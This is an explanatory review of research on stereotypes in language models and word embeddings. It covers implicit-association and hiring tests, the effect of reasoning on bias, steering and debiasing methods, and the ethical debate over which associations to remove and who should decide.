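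In spring 2024, Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant associations for 19. The exceptions were names of Asian and Hispanic origin. For sexual orientation, the models favoured gay people. GPT-4 had looked nearly unbiased on earlier tests. For example, when a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast between direct and indirect questions in ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

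A high score doesn't necessarily mean a strong association. The model has to choose one of two names for every word, so a weak preference could decide every choice, much as a tiny gap between cosines can produce a large WEAT effect size. Earlier answers may also influence later ones, since a model trained to continue patterns may keep writing "white" next to pleasant words after doing so three times. In a list that doesn't mention people, "black" next to "horrible" could also refer only to the colour.

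A low score can be misleading too. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used the same kind of test on medical topics and found an average score of 0.38, with DeepSeek-Chat at 0.47 and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, at 0.22. Bai and colleagues also found that larger models tended to score higher. Larger models may have learned more stereotypes, but a small model that often fails to follow the instructions would also score close to zero, because its answers would be partly random.

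### From associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues tested whether models act on these associations by writing a matching set of decisions. In one, the model made up short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then suggested which should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. In another, it assigned a Black and a White candidate to jobs as a secretary and an executive. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop and the White candidate the executive job.

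The models refused to answer about 20% of the decision questions but never refused the word test. The paper's test statistic implies that about 61% of the remaining decisions went against the disadvantaged group, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. This is an average over eight models and 21 stereotypes, so some combinations were much worse.

GPT-4's association score also helped to predict its decisions. Each one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, so a 50% chance at a score of 0 would become about 73% at a score of 1. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, one after the other, so it could have matched its decision to the associations it had just listed. In that case, the link might not exist when someone asks only for the decision.

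The researchers also calculated WEAT scores from two of OpenAI's embedders, because they had no access to GPT-4's own vectors. Their correlation with GPT-4's word test results was only 0.36 for individual prompts, but 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. The scores also predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than the word test did. An embedder can therefore roughly indicate which stereotypes a related chat model has learned, but not how that model will answer a particular question.

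GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues described only one person and asked for a yes or no. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time, close to the 100% for humanities. An employer who asks a model about applicants one at a time may therefore see less bias than one who asks it to divide jobs between them.

GPT-4 mostly failed to identify the bias when the researchers asked it to check its own answers. *Could you be wrong* (2025) had more success by prompting ChatGPT to question what it had just written, and ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its associations. The model evidently had the information needed to recognise the stereotype but did not use it when matching the words.

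### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps, in which they can detect a stereotype before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test with and without these steps. They used 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in Bai and colleagues' study and ran each test 50 times.

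The last two columns below convert the scores into the average share of words the model matched with the stereotype, which would be 50% without bias.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Stereotyped matches without | Stereotyped matches with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 71% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
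| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 73% | 73% |

Reasoning made a large difference for Claude and almost none for Gemini or Llama. The result for OpenAI is harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models that may differ in more than reasoning. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the scores may not apply to later models.

A second experiment suggests why the scores fell. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral words, but people mostly write about causing bad things and restoring good ones. The models tended to match words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not weaken this tendency, and the scores rose slightly for GPT and Claude. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken associations from text in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it may bring in values from later training, which discourages social stereotypes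 but not associations like the one between "restore" and pleasant words. If so, the stereotyped associations are still in the model and could reappear when it answers without reasoning.

### How names and occupations affect each other

An and colleagues tested whether stating a person's occupation changes how their four models represent the person's name. They told each model that a named person is, for example, a nurse, and then asked whether that person is male or female. Occupations held mostly by women moved the name's vector towards the female end of the gender direction and made "female" a more likely answer. Occupations held mostly by men had the opposite effect. In every model except OLMo-7B, the vectors of names used by both women and men moved more than those of clearly male or female names.

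First names also influenced which occupation the models inferred. The researchers took 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, with names and pronouns removed, inserted each of 470 first names in turn, and asked the models to name the person's occupation. Llama 3.1 8B recognised dietitians more often when they had a feminine name and pastors more often when they had a masculine one. For one pastor's biography, it answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan but "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah.

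Because only the name changed, this experiment shows that the models used it. The correlations with a name's femininity were 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors, but they measure how regular the effect was, not how large. Even a rise of one percentage point could produce a correlation near 1 if it was steady from masculine to feminine names.

An and colleagues then checked whether the vectors could predict the bias. For each occupation, they measured how closely a name's position on the gender direction matched the probability of the right answer. Across occupations, this measure correlated with the bias in the answers at 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. But it missed bias for nurses and journalists, and suggested bias for physicians and accountants where the answers showed none. They did not change the vectors to see whether the answers changed, so the gender direction may accompany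 the bias without causing it.

### When the sentence makes no difference

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested whether a sentence can override a stereotype in a Dutch version of BERT that they trained. They wrote 5,148 sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and checked whether the vector for the profession fell on the female or male side of a gender direction. The side matched the gender of the sentence's subject in 82.5% of stereotypical sentences, but in only 43.7% of those that went against the stereotype.

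Some Dutch professions have a feminine ending, as in "verpleegster" for a female nurse. With such an ending, the vector was on the female side in 97% of stereotypical sentences about women and 83% of the others. Without one, the subject hardly mattered. Rearranging the paper's figures gives the share of these sentences in which the profession was on the female side:

| Profession | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
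|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by men | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly done by women | 60% | 60% |

Klein and colleagues describe a tendency to treat unmarked professions as male. The table shows a slightly different pattern, in which professions that mostly women do fell on the female side more often than not, even when the subject was a man. The vector varied with the profession and hardly at all with the person.

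The result may not apply to larger models. Klein and colleagues trained theirs on books containing about 26 million words, compared with 3.3 billion for the original BERT, which may be too little text for a model to learn to use such clues. In An and colleagues' models, the surrounding words did shift the vectors. Klein and colleagues also examined only the profession's vector, so the model could have encoded the person's gender elsewhere, such as in the vector for "she". They didn't test the model's outputs, so we don't know whether it would have used "he" for the plumber.

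### Changing a direction inside the model

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), Fuentes and Mueller looked for a direction that represents a model's estimate of someone's competence. They averaged the vectors for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Adding this direction to a model's vectors while the model answered questions made its answers more complex, and subtracting it made them simpler.

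They then used the same direction while three models judged 111 résumés for an IT job. These are the shares of applicants that each model would have hired:

| Model | Direction subtracted | No change | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction clearly can affect hiring, but it may not represent competence in every model, because rejected applicants in Llama often had higher competence scores than accepted ones. Fuentes and Mueller also built a direction specifically for hiring, and subtracting it cut Llama's hiring rate to 2.7%. Some effect was to be expected, because they had chosen where in the model to apply it by looking for the largest effect on 20 prompts from the same set of résumés.

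The evidence that a person's group affects the competence score is mixed. The paper's text reports differences by race, gender and income, but the caption to its main chart mentions no significant differences for gender or race. The reported differences also don't always follow familiar stereotypes. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to people who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or on a low income.

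In the hiring task, the researchers found no significant difference in hiring rates between groups. They conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model, which may well be true. But adding or subtracting a whole direction can be a much larger change than replacing one name with another. The experiment shows that a large enough difference in the competence score would change who gets hired, but it doesn't show that the differences between groups are that large. A more direct test would remove only the part of the score that comes from a person's group and see whether any hiring decisions changed.

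### Do the old corrections still work?

In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried several corrections on language models, including INLP, which repeatedly deletes directions that reveal gender. They used pairs of sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "Girls tend to be more determined than boys". The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50 is the target. A second score measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful sentence than to a nonsensical one, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys".

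These are the results for gender, with changes in the second score given in percentage points:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: stereotype score | Llama-3-8B: change in language score | Mistral-7B: stereotype score | Mistral-7B: change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.3 | – | 70.2 | – |
| SentenceDebias | 68.6 | −0.2 | 68.4 | −0.6 |
| INLP | 68.2 | −1.4 | 69.2 | +0.4 |
| Self-Debias | 65.5 | −40.0 | 61.8 | −39.3 |
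| BiasEdit | 49.2 | −13.4 | 46.2 | −8.8 |

SentenceDebias and INLP, the two methods that delete directions, barely changed either model. INLP did no better for race or religion. It worked on the smaller Gemma-2B, where it reduced the gender score from 69.3 to 52.2, but the language score fell by 12.5 points. One possible reason for the weak results is that a language model has many layers and a separate vector for every word in the sentence, so even if a method removes gender from one set of vectors, the model may still get it from another.

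Deleting a direction can still work for the narrower purpose of removing grammatical gender. In Spanish, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine, and this grammatical gender can distort measurements of social stereotypes. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, removed a direction for grammatical gender from the vectors of Spanish and French encoders. On average, their best method closed 93% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for objects and kept 82% of the gap between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" ("actress"). They tested only the vectors, so the effect on systems that use them is unknown.

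Training on text with the gendered words swapped, another method from word embeddings, has had uneven results. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), Hossain, Haque and colleagues continued BERT's training on such text. A score based on the model's choice between "he" and "she" in sentences about professions fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and they report no loss of performance on other tasks. However, training on swapped text directly teaches a model to use both pronouns equally often with each profession, so this test was likely to show an improvement. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the same approach lowered GPT-2 medium's gender score only from 65.6 to 63.3. They didn't run it on the larger models.

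BiasEdit, Xu and colleagues' own method, changes some of the model's weights instead of its vectors. Small additional networks learn which changes make the two sentences in each pair equally probable without changing the probability of nonsense sentences. This brought the gender scores close to 50. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on general abilities as little to none, but Llama's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, and its language score fell by 13.4 points. Mistral lost less, falling from 64.3% to 62.9% on the same questions.

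A stereotype score of 50 is also weak evidence that a model is unbiased. A model that considers "soft" and "determined" equally likely descriptions of girls is still generalising about girls, and a model that chose at random would also score 50. Xu and colleagues measured the probability of sentences, not decisions about people, so their results don't show whether an edited model would still give Julia the wedding workshop.

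## Which associations should be removed, and who decides?

Every correction requires someone to choose what to remove, even if they only choose which dictionary to trust. Insults are an easy case. The link between "nurse" and "she" is harder, because most nurses in many countries are women, so the link partly reflects a fact. Some researchers would delete such a link from the embedding, and others would keep it and correct what programs do with it. Either group could also keep an uncorrected copy for research.

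Machine translation illustrates the disagreement. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". In their 2016 preprint, Caliskan and colleagues reported that Google Translate translated "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." It chose "he" for most of the 50 occupations they tried and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender association of each occupation's word vector almost perfectly predicted the choice.

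Suppose nine nurses in ten are women. A translator that always writes "she" for a nurse is right 90% of the time, which is the best any way of guessing can do, but it is wrong about every male nurse. Choosing "she" at random 90% of the time would match the share of women in the workforce, but it would be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and would still call 90% of male nurses "she".

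### Deleting the link

Bolukbasi and colleagues argue for removal because the widespread use of embeddings tends to amplify the stereotypes in them. A translation program does this when it makes every nurse a woman, although 90% of nurses are women. A second reason is that a program shouldn't apply a group's statistics to an individual. Removing the association from the embedding also helps users who never think about gender.

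Deleting the association removes one bad reason for choosing "she", but it doesn't give a translation program a good way to choose a pronoun. If "nurse" is equally close to "he" and "she", the choice will depend on some other difference, such as "he" being more common in the training text. The program would then choose "he" and be wrong about nine nurses in ten.

Removing an association also takes away information that other tasks need. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of a program that reads historical job advertisements and relies on stereotyped associations to infer whether men or women did the work.

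Applying group statistics to individuals isn't always wrong, either. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that offers flu shots to older adults before younger ones. Older people face a higher risk on average, so ignoring age would be unfair to them.

### Keeping the link and correcting the decision

Caliskan and colleagues are sceptical of debiasing, which they call "fairness through blindness". They argue that an AI system first perceives the world and then acts, and that debiasing distorts its perception when the problem lies in its actions. People also absorb prejudiced associations, but they can learn an explicit rule against acting on them. In their preprint, Caliskan and colleagues propose building AI systems with similar rules. A translation system could keep the link between "nurse" and "she" but follow a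 rule never to choose a pronoun from an occupation alone, and offer both translations.

The preprint also argues that correcting the representation necessarily harms meaning and accuracy. Hard debiasing barely changed benchmark scores, so the claim is too strong for that method, although the benchmarks would miss many kinds of damage. A better argument against correcting the representation is that ideas of prejudice change over time and differ between cultures, and a company can rewrite a rule in its own translator more easily than anyone can recall vectors that thousands of people have downloaded.

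This approach is weak because it depends on someone noticing each decision. Readers can see a wrong pronoun, but an applicant whom an embedder ranks eleventh instead of ninth will probably never find out. Explicit values also don't reliably override associations. In Apsel and Jones's tests, reasoning before answering reduced stereotyped answers in some language models but hardly at all in others.

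### Keeping an uncorrected copy

Historians and social scientists often want to keep the stereotypes so they can study them. Garg and colleagues could not have done their study of a century of text with corrected vectors, since its bias scores track events such as the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s, as Bansal (2022) points out in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*. Ghosh and Wilson quote a similar warning from other researchers that removing gender or race from a model may severely hamper its use in gender studies or critical race theory.

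However, *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that collections of text often don't mirror reality. If "nurse" moved closer to "she" in newspapers from one decade to another, the workforce might have changed, or journalists might have started writing more about nurses' private lives. A historian would need employment records to tell these explanations apart.

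Storing a second copy adds almost no expense, but a developer may pick the wrong one. A file of vectors contains only words and numbers, so any warning has to go somewhere else.

### Does accuracy excuse a stereotype?

"Birds fly" sounds true even though penguins don't, but "nurses are women" sounds wrong to many people even where nine nurses in ten are women. One explanation from the philosophy of language is that people tend to reject a generic sentence when its exceptions have an alternative property of their own, however common the stated property is. A male nurse has such a property, being a man, whereas a penguin merely lacks the ability to fly. People reject "people are right-handed" for the same reason. On this account, the proportion of nurses who are women doesn't justify the triple (nurse, HasProperty, female). Philosophers disagree about whether generics do more to spread prejudice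 than other sentences about groups do.

Adding "most" makes the sentence true but leaves another problem. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning the circumstances in which one can legitimately extend it to new cases. People who believe a statistic also make unspoken assumptions about where it holds. If those assumptions are mistaken, an accurate statistic still leads to bad reasoning, whether it concerns people or anything else. "Most nurses are women" may be accurate for one country this year, but it doesn't follow that most nurses will be women in thirty years, or that men would be worse at the job. Embeddings make this error especially likely because the cosine between "nurse" and "she" includes no information about when, where or why the association holds.

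The reason matters because a correct statistic can result from an injustice. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, illustrates this with a program that predicts whether people are good with computers. It finds the people in its training data who are closest in age to the new person and takes a majority vote. The data may wrongly show older people as bad with computers because the programmer collected an unrepresentative sample or labelled people according to a prejudice. Better data would fix either problem. But the pattern could also be real, perhaps because society has given older people fewer chances to learn. Careful sampling would then reproduce the pattern, and the program would judge a 75-year-old programmer by it without containing any rule about age.

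Johnson also mentions a screening program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, whose developer had carefully studied how staff chose applicants. In 1988 an inquiry found that the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. It may have done so because it accurately modelled the staff's decisions.

A program can stay biased after the sensitive attribute is deleted, because other attributes can stand in for it, as a postcode can for race. Johnson calls this the proxy problem. Some proxies also carry useful information, so limiting a program's use of them can make its judgements less accurate. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

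Two definitions of fairness that Kraft and Usbeck describe show why someone has to choose. Demographic parity requires a program to predict "nurse" equally often for women and men. Predictive parity requires those predictions to be correct equally often. Take 1,000 women, 90 of them nurses, and 1,000 men, 10 of them nurses:

- If the program names 90 people from each group, it could be right about all the women but at most 10 of the men, or 11%.
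- If it names 10 from each group, it could be right about everyone it names, but it would miss 80 of the 90 female nurses.

The program can therefore satisfy both definitions only by giving up something else, such as finding most of the nurses, and no calculation can determine whether that is worth it.

Some philosophers focus on who is harmed by the mistakes. Guessing the wrong pronoun for a nurse is an annoyance, but a hospital that assumes a male applicant can't be a nurse denies him a job. If 90% of nurses are women, that figure could be good enough for guessing the pronoun and far too weak for judging the applicant. The hospital can still use it to estimate how many of its nurses will take maternity leave, because that estimate is about the group.

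### Harmful to whom?

Researchers who remove an association often don't explain what harm it does. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software, 54 of which dealt with embeddings. They compared the harms that papers gave as their motivation with the harms that the papers' methods measured or reduced:

| Concern | Papers with a method for it | Papers giving it as a motivation |
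|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 58 | 50 |
| Representational harms other than stereotypes | 43 | 52 |
| Suspect correlations with features of a group's language | 42 | 47 |
| Unfair allocation of jobs, loans and so on | 4 | 30 |
| None stated, or only a vague one | 0 | 23 |

(A paper can count in several rows, and the table leaves out 20 surveys and similar papers.)

The row on unfair allocation is the most informative, because papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by its possible effects on hiring without measuring those effects. Blodgett and colleagues think this justification also understates the importance of stereotyping, which they consider harmful in itself because language helps to maintain social hierarchies. They ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why.

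The association between "nurse" and "she" can cause different harms in different applications. A translation system that calls every nurse "she" misdescribes male nurses. A careers website that shows nursing jobs mainly to women may steer them away from better-paid work and hides openings from men. A story generator that makes every nurse a woman repeats an expectation about both men and women. These harms affect different people and need different tests, and a single WEAT score doesn't measure any of them.

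The advice has had limited effect. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers published over ten years at four leading venues and found that 155 (82%) gave no definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. Of these, 61 offered examples, and the other 94 only used or defined a metric. Only three papers published after Blodgett and colleagues' review explicitly cited it when defining bias. Ghosh and Wilson looked at only the first 250 search results for each of two venues, so their percentages are approximate, but the sampling is unlikely to explain a majority this large.

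### Which groups are missing?

Most of the research concerns gender. In Ghosh and Wilson's review, 151 papers (79.9%) covered it, compared with 30.2% for race or ethnicity, 20.6% for age, 19.1% for religion and 13.2% for nationality. Researchers often said they chose gender because labelled data were easy to find. Some treated it as a test case and expected their methods to work for other groups, but that would have to be checked for each group.

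Of the 151 papers, 138 covered only women and men. The gender direction has the same limit, because it runs between "he" and "she". Making "nurse" equally distant from both doesn't correct its distance from words for non-binary people. LEACE can give any number of groups the same average vector, but someone has to supply labelled examples, and the older GloVe vectors don't contain the word "nonbinary".

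Only a few of the papers deal with caste, disability, stuttering, or lesser-known dialects of Arabic and German. Ghosh and Wilson worry that systems will become fairer for some marginalised people but not others. Even studies of well-covered groups often take a Western view, for example by comparing gender stereotypes with US employment figures.

Averaging scores by gender or race alone can hide differences between combined identities. Suppose a program gives White men and Black women a score of 1, and White women and Black men a score of 0, with equal numbers in each group. Women and men both average 0.5, and so do Black and White people, so separate tests for gender and race find nothing. About a third of the papers combined gender with some aspect of identity other than race, and 18% combined it with race or ethnicity. Blodgett and colleagues note that a few methods test for the "angry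 Black woman" stereotype, which separate word lists for women and Black people could miss.

Other languages need different corrections. Spanish has no single everyday word for "nurse" to neutralise, only "enfermera" for a woman and "enfermero" for a man. A researcher would have to check whether the two words differ in anything besides gender, such as how often they appear near "chief" or "kind". Turkish, by contrast, uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a researcher would have to calculate the gender direction from other words, such as those for "woman" and "man".

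### Whose judgement is in the lists?

Small groups of people have made many of these decisions, usually without intending to decide for everyone. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowdworkers which analogies were stereotyped. Kraft and Usbeck point out that most of Wikipedia's authors are White men, whose interests shape the knowledge graphs built from it. The people who design a graph's categories also decide, for example, how many spouses a person can have in the graph, or whether to class someone as a terrorist or a protester.

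Two groups of crowdworkers can also define the same stereotype quite differently. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compares the gender questions in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two language-model tests written by crowdworkers. StereoSet mostly covers personality traits, as in "He's a brute, just like a typical male". CrowS-Pairs mostly covers behaviour, such as whose duty it is to wash the dishes. The two tests' rankings of a set of BERT-style models had a correlation of only 0.33. Correcting faulty questions raised it to 0.45, and balancing the kinds of stereotype raised it to 0.67. A developer who corrects a model until it passes one test has therefore accepted one group of crowdworkers' idea of what a gender stereotype is.

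The people who write annotators' instructions influence the results, as do the annotators themselves. Blodgett and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators rated how offensive tweets were. Those alerted to differences between dialects were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African American English as offensive.

Caliskan and colleagues raise the harder case of mental illness, which people associate with stigma more than they do physical illness. Embeddings contain the same pattern. In the preprint, they ask whether this is a prejudice and who should decide whether to correct it, but they leave both questions open. Blodgett and colleagues would start with the people affected and give them some power over the system, including the power to argue that nobody should build it. For the link between "nurse" and "she", that means asking nurses, who may disagree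 with each other. A male nurse tired of being called "she" might want the link removed, while a union studying why a mostly female profession is badly paid might need it kept.
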